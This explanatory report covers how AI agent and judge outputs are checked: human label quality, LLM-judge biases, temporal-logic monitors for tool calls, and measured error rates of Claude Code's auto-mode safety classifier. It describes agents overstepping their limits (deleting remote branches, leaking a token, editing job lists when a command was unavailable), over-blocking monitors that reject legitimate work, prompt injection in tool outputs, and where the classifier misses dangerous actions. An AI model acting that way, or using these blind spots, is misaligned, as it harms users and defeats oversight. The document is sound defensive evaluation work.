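The human labels that serve as ground truth for rules like Rule 2 are often doubtful. Seo and colleagues collected 1,749 statements, each with a document and a label, from 14 public test sets. They inspected by hand the 344 cases in which a model's answer differed from the label and three LLM judges found the model's stated reasons sound. The label was wrong in 117 cases, the example was ambiguous in 159, and the model was clearly mistaken in the other 68. The human annotators initially agreed on 52.4% of the 344 cases, though these were selected to be the hardest ones.

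Atasoy and colleagues had two people review summaries on which the original label and the two models didn't all agree. Working independently, the reviewers agreed with each other on 83% to 88% of these summaries. When both models contradicted the label, the reviewers sided with the models 71% of the time in one collection and 87% in the other. These figures probably overstate the models' accuracy, because the reviewers saw the models' reasons before deciding, and the models' verdicts counted in the deciding vote if the reviewers still disagreed after discussion.

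Making people choose between yes and no causes part of the trouble. Suppose every labeller finds both answers defensible for "a month", but most pick "supported" because they have to pick one. The shop then marks a judge wrong for answering "unsupported", which every labeller considered reasonable. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, recommend letting people select every answer they consider reasonable. When they tested five commercial models as judges of toxic comments, the usual method selected a judge that performed 34% worse by this standard than the best choice.

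Raw agreement with the labels can also mislead. If 2% of replies break Rule 2, a checker that passes everything agrees with the ground truth 98% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of cases on which the two sides agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each side uses each label. For the checker that passes everything, both are 0.98, so $\kappa$ is 0.

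Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges and found that about 85% agreement with people on MT-Bench, a widely used set of answer comparisons, corresponded to a kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of only about 0.48. Chance agreement, their explanation for the gap, can't account for all of it, because 85% agreement on three equally common labels would give a kappa of about 0.78. The kappa probably also includes the pairs that people called ties, which the agreement figure leaves out.

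Some requirements are too vague to label. Anthropic's guide suggests that two experts should be able to reach the same verdict independently, and the requirement "be polite" fails that test. The shop can replace it with narrower questions, such as "Does the reply blame the customer?" and "Does the reply use sarcasm?" These questions also need careful wording. *Using Human-LLM Disagreement to Improve Checklist-Based Quality Appraisal* (2026) found that conditional phrasing and unclear scope caused many of the disagreements between people and models.

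Specific criteria seem easier to judge. In *From Program Slices to Causal Clarity* (2026), a study of explanations of software failures, judges agreed with people 74% to 88% of the time on criteria about causes and remedies, but only about 58% of the time on brevity. The judges rated about 90% of the explanations as brief, while people rated 58% as brief. *OpenBioRQ* (2026), a test of research agents, replaced general scores with a fixed checklist for each question, and the rank correlation between judges rose from 0.35 to 0.82.

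*Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) reports that splitting and clarifying rubrics made judges agree more with each other but no more with humans. The procedure also allowed code to check criteria in place of a judge, but none of the 75 narrower criteria qualified. Narrower questions can miss part of the original requirement. For example, a reply can be rude without blame or sarcasm. People also tend to revise their criteria once they start labelling.

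### How often judges get it wrong

Tamber and colleagues tested how well checkers detect unsupported content. Without labelled examples, no checker averaged more than 78% balanced accuracy, which means its false positive and false negative rates averaged at least 22%. On the hardest collection, OpenAI's o3-mini scored best, at 68.8%. Its score rose to 84.0% when they showed it nine other summaries of the same article with human labels. It then missed 19% of the bad summaries and flagged 13% of the good ones. The shop could easily copy this method, because thousands of replies concern the same policy and it only has to label a few of them.

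That judge also flagged 34 of 84 summaries whose only additions were true but absent from the article. The shop's assistant might similarly add that banks can take a few days to show a refund, so the shop has to specify in Rule 2 whether such additions count as violations.

In Atasoy and colleagues' tests, GPT-5 Mini matched the original labels for 88.7% of the summaries in the larger collection. A checker that passed everything would have matched 81.6%, because that share of the summaries contained nothing unsupported. GPT-5 Mini's 86.0% in the other collection is more impressive, since about half of those summaries had unsupported content. GPT-5 Mini is a small model from 2025, and current models probably do better.

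When a judge compares two answers, their order can affect which one it picks. In tests that Norman and colleagues ran in March and April 2026 with built-in reasoning switched off, the small model Qwen 3 8B favored one position about 69% of the time, while Gemini 2.5 Pro split almost evenly. Qwen was also the most repeatable judge, with a test–retest reliability of 0.992 out of 1, so a judge can be very consistent and still badly biased. The shop avoids this bias under Rule 2 because the judge sees one reply at a time.

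Answer length had almost no effect in those tests, with correlations below 0.011 for all 21 judges. But in *Judging the Judges* (2026), most of the five models preferred longer answers, while Claude Sonnet 4 preferred shorter ones.

Many judges also favour their own output. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, answer 620 real questions from doctors and then rank all eight answers without seeing which model wrote them. On average, a model ranked its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other seven models did. All eight models favoured their own answers, and the effect persisted without a rubric. Better writing can't explain the difference, because the models were ranking the same answer, but the comparison doesn't show which judge was right.

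In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) compared judges' verdicts with exact checks by code. On writing rules such as "no commas", the 12 judges were 81% to 91% accurate, which is a good reason to check such rules with code instead. Self-preference on these rules was mostly slight, and statistically significant for only two judges.

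GPT-5 judged 97% of the programming tests correctly, but when a program failed a test, GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to pass it wrongly if it had written the program itself. This needn't be favouritism, since the misunderstanding that caused the bug may also have kept GPT-5 from seeing it. Similarly, a model that both writes and checks the shop's replies may misread the policy both times. A judge from another model family is safer, although different models share some errors.

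### Sixteen pairs of judge and criterion

In April 2026, Gupta and Kumar (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, examined whether reliability depends more on the judge or on the criterion. Four judges scored eight summaries of each of 30 news articles from 1 to 5 on four criteria. The closest to Rule 2 is consistency, which means factual agreement with the article. For each score, Gupta and Kumar computed a prediction set, a range of scores designed to include the human score at least 90% of the time. A set containing all five scores is useless, because it rules nothing out. The average sizes were:

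| Judge | Relevance | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 3.17 | 4.51 | 4.76 | 4.99 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 2.82 | 3.04 | 4.97 | 4.93 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 2.99 | 3.62 | 4.48 | 4.76 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 3.06 | 4.47 | 4.98 | 4.99 |

Averaged over judges, the criteria range from 3.0 to 4.9, while the judges' averages range only from 3.9 to 4.4. The criterion therefore matters more than the judge, and no judge did well on consistency. That is a bad sign for Rule 2, but it is partly due to the prompt, which named the criterion without defining it and asked for a single number with no explanation. The judges may not have applied the intended meaning of "consistency". They were also older and mostly mid-sized models. A team with similar results should try a better rubric before paying for a better judge.

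Gupta and Kumar suggest using the size of the set to decide which cases to send to a person. Size is a limited guide to how hard a summary is to judge, because their method applies the same margin to every summary for a given judge and criterion. With a margin of two points, a score of 3 gives a set from 1 to 5, while a score of 5 gives a set from 3 to 5. The second set is smaller only because the scale ends at 5.

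They also had the judges compare summaries in pairs and looked for circular preferences, where a judge prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. No consistent scoring could produce this. Random choices would make 25% of triples circular, but the judges' rates were between 0.8% and 4.1%. Gupta and Kumar emphasise that 33% to 67% of articles had at least one circle, depending on the judge and criterion. But each article's eight summaries form 56 triples, so even if only 2% of triples were circular, spread at random, about two-thirds of articles would have at least one circle.

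On the worst single article, however, 30% of the triples were circular with Mistral Small, which is no better than random choice. Rule 2 doesn't require ranking, but the shop might use a judge to choose among three versions of its assistant. If the judge's preferences are circular, any of the three can win, depending on which two the shop compares first.

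## How are rules about the order of events checked when a model labels the events?

Code can check Rule 1 if it can read identity checks and refunds from the tool log. An outside auditor may have only the transcript, where the same events appear as "thanks, that matches our records" and "the money is on its way". A language model can label which lines count as a check and which as a refund, or it can read the whole transcript and judge directly whether the assistant followed the rule. So far, the evidence favours using the model only to label the events and having a monitor check the rule.

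In *Formal Methods Meet LLMs*, Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith (2026) call this arrangement TRAC (Temporal Rule Assessment and Compliance). At each step, a labeler reads the transcript so far and lists the predicates that are true, such as "refund". The monitor receives only this list and uses it to update a formula in linear temporal logic. The labeler can be a language model, a classifier, code or a person. TRAC needs only the assistant's inputs and outputs, so it works on old logs as well as live conversations. An extended version also predicts violations and intervenes.

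### Rule 1, step by step

TRAC's monitor uses a technique called progression. After each step, it rewrites the formula into whatever the rest of the conversation still has to satisfy. "Always $p$" requires $p$ now and "always $p$" afterwards. "$p$ until $q$" requires either $q$ now, or $p$ now and "$p$ until $q$" afterwards. If $R$ stands for Rule 1, "$\neg\,\text{refund}$ until $\text{check}$", one step turns it into

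$$\text{check now}\ \lor\ (\neg\,\text{refund now}\ \land\ R).$$

The monitor fills in the two "now" parts from the labels and simplifies:

| Step | Transcript | Labels | Formula after the step | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Customer: "I'd like my money back." | none | false ∨ (true ∧ R) = R | undecided |
| 2 | Assistant: "What's your postcode?" | none | false ∨ (true ∧ R) = R | undecided |
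| 3 | Assistant: "Thanks, that matches our records." | check | true ∨ (true ∧ R) = true | satisfied |

If the assistant instead says at step 3 that the money is on its way, the label is "refund". The formula becomes false ∨ (false ∧ R), which is false, so the verdict is "violated".

The result can depend on how much text counts as one step. If one reply announces a refund and then an identity check, both labels are true at the same step, so the formula is true even though the refund came first. The shop can avoid this by treating each sentence as a step, which TRAC allows.

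Many monitors compile their rules into a state machine in advance. Progression instead keeps each rule as a separate formula, so the monitor can report which rule was broken, and the shop can add a rule without rebuilding anything. TRAC also stores the steps at which the formula changed, as evidence for the verdict. However, progression can report "undecided" when the verdict is already certain. For example, "either a refund happens eventually or none ever does" is true of every conversation, but progression leaves this formula unchanged and reports "undecided" until a refund happens. Such formulas are probably rare in practice.

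Alamdari and colleagues prove that TRAC is sound if the labeler is perfect, meaning it never reports a false predicate and never omits a relevant true one. In that case, if TRAC reports "violated", no continuation of the conversation can satisfy the formula, and if it reports "satisfied", no continuation can violate it. No language model is a perfect labeler, so in practice the theorem guarantees only that the monitor adds no errors of its own, and a wrong label can still lead to a wrong verdict.

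### Labelers against judges

The main experiments used three simulated environments: a delivery problem with one truck and 20 packages, a text-based cooking game, and a science game in which the agent measures a temperature. Several language models acted as agents, and their prompts included rules such as "package 2 must be delivered before package 1". Alamdari and colleagues then compared ways of finding violations in the logs. For ground truth, they ran the same monitor on exact labels computed by code from each environment's state.

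Each method's F1 score combines precision $P$ (the share of its reports that are right) and recall $r$ (the share of real cases it finds) as $2Pr/(P+r)$. Over 40 runs, TRAC with a language model as labeler had the highest F1 in all three environments. Even with a small labeler, it beat much larger models that judged the logs directly, including Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Some judges also received the correct labels for every step, but their scores didn't reliably improve. This suggests that the judges could not keep track of the rules even when they were told what had happened.

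The comparison favours TRAC in two ways. The ground truth comes from TRAC's own monitor, so any oddity in how that monitor counts repeated violations can lower a judge's score but not TRAC's. The judges also had to compare every action with every rule in a single answer, and the truck problem had 27 rules, while the labelers had the easier task of deciding what was true of one action. A judge that handled one rule at a time might have done better. All the models in this experiment date from 2025 or earlier.

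A second set of tests used artificial traces, in which each step described something like a red oval next to a deer. Labelling was trivial, and the model only had to say whether a complete trace satisfied a rule. Half the traces did, so guessing would score 50%. The simple rule required event A and then, at some later step, event B. The complex rule could be satisfied by any of 16 sequences of events.

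Alamdari and colleagues varied the gap between A and B from 1 to 1,000 steps. On the simple rule, smaller models began to fail at a gap of about 10 steps and their accuracy fell almost to chance, while frontier models remained accurate. On the complex rule, the frontier models also got worse as the gap grew, and the smaller ones dropped to chance. The pattern was similar when the models had to check up to 20 rules at once. Neither more precise wording nor adding the formula reliably helped.

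Traces with longer gaps were also longer overall, so the test can't show whether gap length or trace length caused the errors. The test with several complex rules has a similar problem, because the typical gap varied with the number of rules. It was about 23 steps with one rule, 117 with five and 40 with twenty.

Rule 1 is about as simple as the simple rule, so a frontier model could probably judge it in a single conversation. A monitor still takes less compute, and it always gives the same verdict for the same labels. The models in these tests had no tools, but a model that could run code might write its own small monitor, which would also check the rule with exact logic.

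### What a wrong label does

Under Rule 1, the labeler can make four kinds of mistake:

- It misses an identity check, so the next refund causes a false alarm.
- It reports a check that didn't happen. The verdict becomes "satisfied", and every later refund passes.
- It misses a refund that came before any check, which hides a violation.
- It reports a refund that didn't happen, before any check, which causes a false alarm.

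Small error rates add up over a long conversation. Suppose a rule requires an identity check before any refund, and the labeler reports a nonexistent refund at 1% of steps. In a conversation with no identity check, the chance of a false alarm within 100 steps is about 63% if the errors are independent, and lower if they cluster in a few conversations. An early check reduces this chance, because false refund labels after the check don't break the rule. If the check is at step 5 and labeled correctly, only the first four steps can cause a false alarm, and the chance is about 4%.

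Labelling accuracy varied by task in tests by Alamdari and colleagues, who call language models very effective labelers. In the science game, all six models labelled 98% to 99% of predicates correctly. In the cooking game, five did about as well and the smallest reached 87%. In the truck problem, all six scored between 77% and 79%. Because models of very different sizes scored so similarly on the truck problem, the lower accuracy may be due to the question rather than the models. The labelling prompt asks about an action, but some truck rules depend on whether an area of the truck is free, which is determined by earlier actions.

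Even a score of 98% can be poor for a rare event such as a refund, so the shop needs the false positive and false negative rates for each predicate.

One wrong label from the model can produce a final verdict that stands for the rest of the conversation. A variant of TRAC restores the original formula after each final verdict and continues monitoring. A single false refund label then causes one false alarm, and the shop can count violations instead of learning only that there was at least one.

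The published algorithm also resets the monitor after "satisfied", which doesn't work for Rule 1. The identity check satisfies the formula, so the monitor starts again and counts the next refund as a violation. The shop should reset only after violations. Even then, if the model misses an identity check, every later refund causes a false alarm, and if it wrongly labels something as a check, the monitor permanently stops detecting violations of the rule. When a reviewer finds a wrong label, the safest remedy is to correct it and rerun the monitor on the stored labels.

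Sensors and networks can also produce unreliable observations, so researchers studied the problem before language models were used to label events. *A Formal Framework for Noisy Runtime Verification* (Ferguson, Logan and Standefer, 2026) models four faults: an event disappears, changes into another, swaps places with its neighbour or appears twice. Its logic can express which rules a given fault leaves unaffected. Repeating an event never changes the outcome under Rule 1, but swapping a check with the refund right after it turns a compliant conversation into a violation. Repetition can change the outcome under a rule about the very next step, such as "after opening a door, go through it".

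An uncertain label can also be left undecided. *Symbolic Runtime Verification for Monitoring under Uncertainties and Assumptions* (2022) carries imprecise or erroneous inputs through the calculation as symbols. If it is unclear whether step 3 was an identity check, the monitor could record the remaining formula as "true if step 3 was a check, otherwise $R$". If a refund follows at step 6, the result is "violated unless step 3 was a check", and a person has to read only step 3 to settle it. For some kinds of rule, the memory this requires grows with the length of the trace.

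A second monitor that reads the raw content can also catch a labelling error. *One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (2026) describes a scripted test, with no language model, in which a misclassified event got past the temporal monitor but a content monitor caught it by looking for a particular string. A content monitor helps only if the shop knows in advance what to look for.

### Rules over tool calls

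Labelling is much easier if the monitor reads structured tool calls, because code can recognise the call, its arguments and often its result without interpreting any prose. A call can have the right format and still be wrong because of what came before it. *Agents as Software* (2026) gives the example of a refund that must wait until the shop has verified the return of the goods.

*AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) records each call's name, arguments, result and position, and its rules can refer to particular values. In the plain version of Rule 1, a check on one customer permits a refund to another. With AgentLTL, the shop can instead require that each customer be checked before receiving a refund. AgentLTL tests each proposed call against the rules before the call runs, but it checks "eventually" rules only when the run ends.

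Elkoussy and Perez tested seven open models on 12 types of task, with 360 runs per model in each setting. Order was the hardest requirement to meet. Without enforcement, the models passed 11% to 69% of the checks on the overall sequence of calls. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the right final answer 94% of the time but passed 15% of the sequence checks, so a test of its answers alone would have missed most of these failures. However, the tasks used artificial arithmetic tools, so these rates are weak evidence of how often a refund assistant would break Rule 1.

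AgentLTL also computes a compliance score, the weighted share of rules that a trace satisfies. When the monitor blocked a bad call with a warning but allowed the same call on a second attempt, the average score rose for five of the seven models, including from 0.60 to 0.87 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. When the monitor ended the run after repeated violations, three models scored lower than with no enforcement. The score depends heavily on the weights, so an assistant that breaks Rule 1 by paying a stranger can still score 95% if that rule carries 5% of the total weight.

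Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026), in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, combine temporal rules with contracts. Their software, ContrAgent, also uses progression. They write "refund only after a policy check" as

$$(\neg\,\text{refund}\ \text{until}\ \text{check})\ \lor\ \text{always}\ \neg\,\text{refund},$$

which has the same form as the weak version of Rule 1. In their formula, "check" is true as soon as the agent calls the tool, even if the check then fails. For Rule 1, the shop would need a predicate that reads the tool's result, which ContrAgent also offers.

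In one of their contracts, the assumption is that a policy service supplies valid authorisation, and the guarantee is that the agent keeps refunds within the authorised limit. When something goes wrong, the report identifies whether the assumption or the guarantee failed, much as Meyer's preconditions and postconditions do for a single call.

Xiao and colleagues tested ContrAgent on customer-service tasks in seven domains, with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the agent. Success is the share of permitted tasks that the agent completed, and safety is the share of forbidden tasks on which the forbidden action was correctly blocked:

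| Method | Success | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| Agent without the rules | 91% | 32% |
| Rules in the agent's prompt | 64% | 94% |
| Second model judging each call | 24% | 98% |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% |

The second model was as safe as ContrAgent, but it blocked so many legitimate actions that the agent was nearly useless.

ContrAgent did less well on recorded runs from 23 models, catching 75.1% of 5,435 unsafe runs. Exact labels for the most influential predicate raised this only to 75.4%, and Xiao and colleagues conclude that the contracts didn't cover the remaining violations. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, it caught only 55% of 95 unsafe runs, so the 98% in the live test may not carry over to other kinds of violation. For 19 of the models, it raised false alarms on less than 1% of safe runs.

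An exact monitor enforces trivial rules as strictly as important ones. On another customer-service test, Claude 3.7 did not complete any task on all four attempts without breaking a rule. Nearly all its otherwise successful runs broke a rule against writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same turn. With that rule excluded, it completed 59%, 26% and 19% of tasks in the three domains on all four attempts without breaking any other rule.

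### What the tool log leaves out

If the assistant tells a customer "your refund is approved" without calling a tool, the log contains no refund. Xiao and colleagues also replayed attacks in which a tool's output contained hidden instructions to the agent. Of the attacks that ContrAgent missed, 82% involved no malicious tool call, for instance because the agent did the damage in its own reply. Their library for the Claude 3.7 test also omits all rules that depend on facts in the shop's database. The monitor relies on the log being accurate, so if the identity tool wrongly reports a match, the monitor counts Rule 1 as satisfied.

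The labelling problem remains when a task or a tool's output is written in prose, so *MENTOR* (2026) combines exact rules over tool calls with a language model that labels those texts. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applies ordering rules while the model is still writing a call. This guarantees that the call complies, but only with rules that someone has written down.

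*SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, points out that ordinary temporal logic can't express a limit on a false positive rate over a moving window, because it can't calculate with numbers. A target such as "at most 1% of this week's replies break Rule 2" needs a more expressive language.

Elkoussy and Perez tried to extend exact checks to the content of answers. Their code requires every name, file path and number in an answer to appear in some tool's output. This check resembles Rule 2 but is much weaker. A reply that promises returns within 30 days would pass even if the policy mentioned 30 days only for repairs. An answer with none of these details passes automatically, and most of the improvement from a stricter prompt came from refusals.

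Elkoussy and Perez compared the code with an LLM judge that read the whole trace. The two agreed on 77.6% of answers, but Cohen's kappa was only 0.09, so they agreed barely more than expected by chance. The code passed 20.9% of answers and the judge 6.4%. These figures mean that only about 2.5% of answers passed both, so the code rejected more than half of the answers that the judge approved. This contradicts Elkoussy and Perez's inference that passing the code's test is necessary, though not sufficient, for the judge's approval. The judge may have been wrong about some of the answers that the code rejected, but the shop couldn't use the code even as a first filter without knowing why the two disagree.

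### When one agent hasn't heard from another

All these monitors read a single trace in a fixed order. Suppose the shop divides the work between an identity agent and a payment agent, which run at the same time and exchange messages. The identity agent confirms a customer, then withdraws the confirmation because someone has reported the account stolen. The payment agent pays the refund after it receives the confirmation but before it receives the withdrawal. In a log sorted by sending time, the withdrawal comes before the payment, so a monitor reading that log would report a violation, even though the payment agent could not have taken the withdrawal into account.

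Bollig (2026), in *Causal Past Logic for Runtime Verification of Distributed LLM Agent Workflows*, describes a similar case, in which an agent merges a code change while the news of a failed test is still on its way. His logic evaluates a rule using only the events that the deciding agent could know about. The notation $@\text{Identity}$ refers to the identity agent's latest event that is visible to the payment agent. The shop's condition for a refund would be

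$$@\text{Identity}.\text{customer} = \text{customer}\ \land\ @\text{Identity}\big((\text{status} \neq \text{withdrawn} \land \text{status} \neq \text{pending})\ \text{since}\ \text{status} = \text{verified}\big).$$

The first part requires the identity agent's latest visible event to concern the right customer. The second requires a confirmation with no later withdrawal. The status "pending" marks the start of work on a new customer, so an old confirmation can't carry over.

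Each message carries the number of each agent's events that the sender knows about and the latest values of the relevant formulas. The recipient keeps whichever entries are newer. Bollig proves that the monitor's result matches the formula's meaning at each event, and the proof assistant Lean has checked the proof. In his code-review example with four agents, the monitor took 0.05 to 0.07 milliseconds per event and added 1.2 kilobytes to each message.

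The proof covers only the information available to the payment agent, so it doesn't show that the customer is genuine. In the stolen-account case, the monitor correctly permits the refund, and the thief gets the money. It is fair not to blame the payment agent, which did nothing wrong, but the loss still occurs. The shop could prevent it by having the identity agent keep its status fixed until the payment is complete, or by delaying large refunds. If a language model sets the status by reading the customer's answers, its mistakes are also passed to the payment agent, and the monitor treats them as correct.

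## How often are deployed monitors wrong, and what do the errors cost?

Anthropic has published measured error rates for a checker in Claude Code, its coding agent, which is a language model that edits files and runs commands on a programmer's computer. Claude Code originally asked the user to approve each command or file change. In auto mode, a second language model, called the classifier, decides instead. Auto mode became the default for new sessions on several subscription plans in August, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

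The classifier's main job is to stop "overeager" actions, in which the agent tries to help but goes further than the user wanted. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* lists incidents at the company. One agent misread an instruction and deleted branches (separate lines of work on a program) from a remote server. Another uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster.

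### What the classifier sees

The classifier doesn't review every action. Actions that can't change anything, such as reading or searching files, run without review, as do actions that the user's settings allow. However, auto mode suspends very broad permissions, such as "run any Python program", because they would let the most dangerous commands skip the check. Edits to files inside the project folder also run without review, since programmers can inspect and undo them later. The classifier reviews everything else, including web requests, edits outside the project folder and shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system).

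For each of these actions, the classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It doesn't read the agent's explanations, because an agent could write that the user had implicitly approved a deletion, and that could mislead the classifier. It doesn't read the results of tool calls either, because an attacker can hide instructions in a web page or file. If a file contains instructions to send the project's passwords to an outside address, the classifier doesn't see them, but it does see the agent trying to send the passwords, which the user didn't ask for.

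Anthropic also tested the classifier with other inputs. It did worse on overeager actions when it also read the explanations and tool results. When it read only the tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked actions that users had plainly requested.

Because of this design, the classifier lacks facts about the system it protects. If the agent cancels "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that job, the classifier can't determine whether the agent found the name in a list or made it up. Anthropic has since added a few facts. For instance, when a command could discard unsaved work, the classifier now receives information about what would be discarded. The error rates from March 2026 therefore describe an earlier version.

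### Two stages and 52 dangerous actions

The classifier works in two stages. The first gives a one-word answer without any reasoning, under instructions to block when in doubt. If it flags the action, the second stage reads the same input again and reasons before it decides. Anthropic measured the errors on three sets of actions:

| Test set | Type of error | After stage 1 | After both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
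| 10,000 real actions from employees' sessions | False positives | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions | Misses | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | Misses | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage can only remove flags, so it can't catch anything the first stage missed. These figures imply that it removed about 95% of the false flags and about 11% of the correct flags on the real overeager actions.

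A miss rate of 17% on 52 actions means nine misses. With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 9% to 30%. That interval also assumes a random sample of dangerous actions, but Anthropic collected these 52 from sessions in which an employee refused the action or somebody flagged it afterwards. Dangerous actions that nobody noticed couldn't enter the set, and the classifier may also be more likely to miss them.

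In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly judged that the user had consented to it. For example, a user asks an agent to "clean up the PR", meaning a proposed set of code changes, and the agent overwrites the project's recorded history. The classifier treats the request as permission, although the user never mentioned the history. It can also treat approval of one action as approval of the next similar one. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's prompt, but every attempted fix did more harm than good. How much "clean up" permits is a question of meaning on which careful people could disagree, as is whether "a month" satisfies the shop's Rule 2.

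### Why most blocks may be mistakes

A false positive rate of 0.4% sounds negligible, but safe actions far outnumber dangerous ones. Suppose that 1 in 1,000 reviewed actions is dangerous, which is an assumption and not a measurement. Then 100,000 actions include 100 dangerous ones, of which the classifier blocks 83 and misses 17. It also blocks 0.4% of the 99,900 safe actions, or about 400. Only 83 of its 483 blocks are correct, which is about 17%. (The miss rate is also 17%, but that is a coincidence.)

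In general, if $b$ is the base rate, $m$ the miss rate and $f$ the false positive rate,

$$\text{share of blocks that are correct} = \frac{b(1-m)}{b(1-m) + (1-b)f}.$$

The result depends heavily on the base rate. For 100,000 actions:

| Dangerous actions | Correct blocks | Misses | False blocks | Share of blocks that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 830 | 170 | 396 | 68% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 83 | 17 | 400 | 17% |
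| 1 in 10,000 | 8 | 2 | 400 | 2% |

The miss rate matters much less here. At 1 in 1,000, the share stays between 15% and 19% for any miss rate between 9% and 30%.

Security researchers know this argument from Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000). The fallacy is to ignore the base rate when judging how likely an alarm is to be real. Axelsson imagines a small computer network that produces a million log records a day, 20 of which come from break-in attempts. Even if a detector catches every attempt, its false positive rate has to be about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, only about 2% are real.

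Axelsson worried most about the people who answer the alarms. Studies of operators in power stations and factories suggested that most would stop trusting a device if half its alarms were false, though nobody had yet run such experiments on intrusion detection.

Auto mode mostly avoids this problem because its blocks go to the agent, which usually finds another way to do the task. A false block then adds one retry. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code escalates to the user. On average, false blocks would reach the 20-block limit after about 235 reviewed actions with the first stage alone, and after about 5,000 with both stages.

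The second stage's extra misses can do far more harm than a retry. If 1 in 1,000 actions is dangerous, the second stage prevents about 8,100 false blocks per 100,000 actions but lets through about 10 more dangerous actions. It is therefore worthwhile only if a miss does less harm than about 800 false blocks. That is probably true when the agent might delete a scratch file, but not when it might delete a company's customer database. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems.

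The number of blocks alone doesn't show that a classifier is useful. At the company Gusto, about 10% of sessions included a block, which Anthropic presents as evidence that the classifier is useful. But at a false positive rate of 0.4%, false blocks alone would produce that 10% if each session had about 26 reviewed actions.

### Are people better?

Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many click without reading, but it is weak evidence of that, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of actions if 1 in 1,000 were dangerous.

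Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 paid testers is much better evidence. The testers did coding work in a prepared environment, knowing that they were being evaluated but not for what. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, while the classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%). Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts.

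Adding a human reviewer like these testers to the classifier would hardly help. The testers refused only six of the 116 commands the classifier missed, so together they would have stopped 89.6% overall.

These testers may have been less careful than programmers usually are, because they had no code or data of their own to lose. The experiment also gives no false positive rate for the testers or the classifier, and a checker that blocked every command would have scored 100%. Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a blog post named after Anthropic's article, agrees that the classifier is better than constant approval prompts. But he notes that it still missed 11% of the commands and wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's safety results.

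Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real sessions from May and June 2026. It used sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review, from users who had agreed to share their data. A model graded how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm meant a score of at least 7 out of 10, where 7 is comparable to deleting rows from a production database. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

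This comparison is weaker than it looks because both figures are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. Suppose the safety systems flag 100 of 10,000 manual sessions and 300 of 10,000 auto mode sessions. The same percentages would mean about six seriously harmful sessions with manual approval and seven in auto mode. Users also choose the mode, and they may prefer manual approval for riskier work.

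The result is also uncertain because it depends on whether the grading model counts a click on "approve" as an explicit request. In a manual session, the user may have approved the action that did the harm. Anthropic reports no error rate for the grading model. It also sells Claude Code and published the comparison to justify the new default, so the result needs independent confirmation.

### A test with 81% misses

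In April 2026, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, tested auto mode on 128 requests that left the limits of the user's permission unclear. The agent had to delete old branches, cancel computing jobs, restart services or remove stored files. A user might ask it to cancel "my stale job for ticket 4812", for example, when someone else's job had almost the same name. Fixed rules determined which items the agent could touch. The agent attempted 253 actions that changed something:

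| Actions | Dangerous | Missed | Safe | Wrongly blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by the classifier | 91 | 64 (70%) | 69 | 22 (32%) |
| File edits that skip the classifier | 51 | 51 (100%) | 42 | 0 |
| All | 142 | 115 (81%) | 111 | 22 (20%) |

Nearly half the misses were edits inside the project folder, which auto mode allows without review. The simulated environment kept its lists of jobs and stored files in that folder. When the agent couldn't find the usual command, it edited the list directly, and the test counted this as changing the actual jobs or stored files. Editing a local list doesn't normally cancel a job on a remote cluster, so the 81% partly reflects how the researchers built the test, although some real projects do keep important settings in such files.

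The miss rate was still 70% for the actions the classifier reviewed, largely because of the choice of cases. Ji and colleagues deliberately placed permitted and forbidden items side by side. The classifier doesn't read tool results, so it often has no information about who owns a job with a similar name. Anthropic's 52 cases came from ordinary work, and somebody had noticed the danger in each. Ji and colleagues describe Anthropic's 17% as a rate on production traffic, which it isn't, but they rightly warn against comparing the two figures directly.

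Dangerous actions were also much more common in this test, at 56% of the total, so 27 of the 49 blocks (55%) were correct. That share is much higher than the 17% calculated above, even though the classifier made far more errors of both kinds.

Some of the labels are uncertain. Another language model, Claude Opus, labeled the actions as safe or dangerous, and a person who checked 50 of its labels agreed with 44. Ji and colleagues calculate that reversing the six disputed labels would change the miss rate by less than 1.5 percentage points. But at the same rate of disagreement, about 30 of the 253 labels would be in dispute. Even if all 30 were safe actions wrongly counted as misses, the miss rate would still be 76%.

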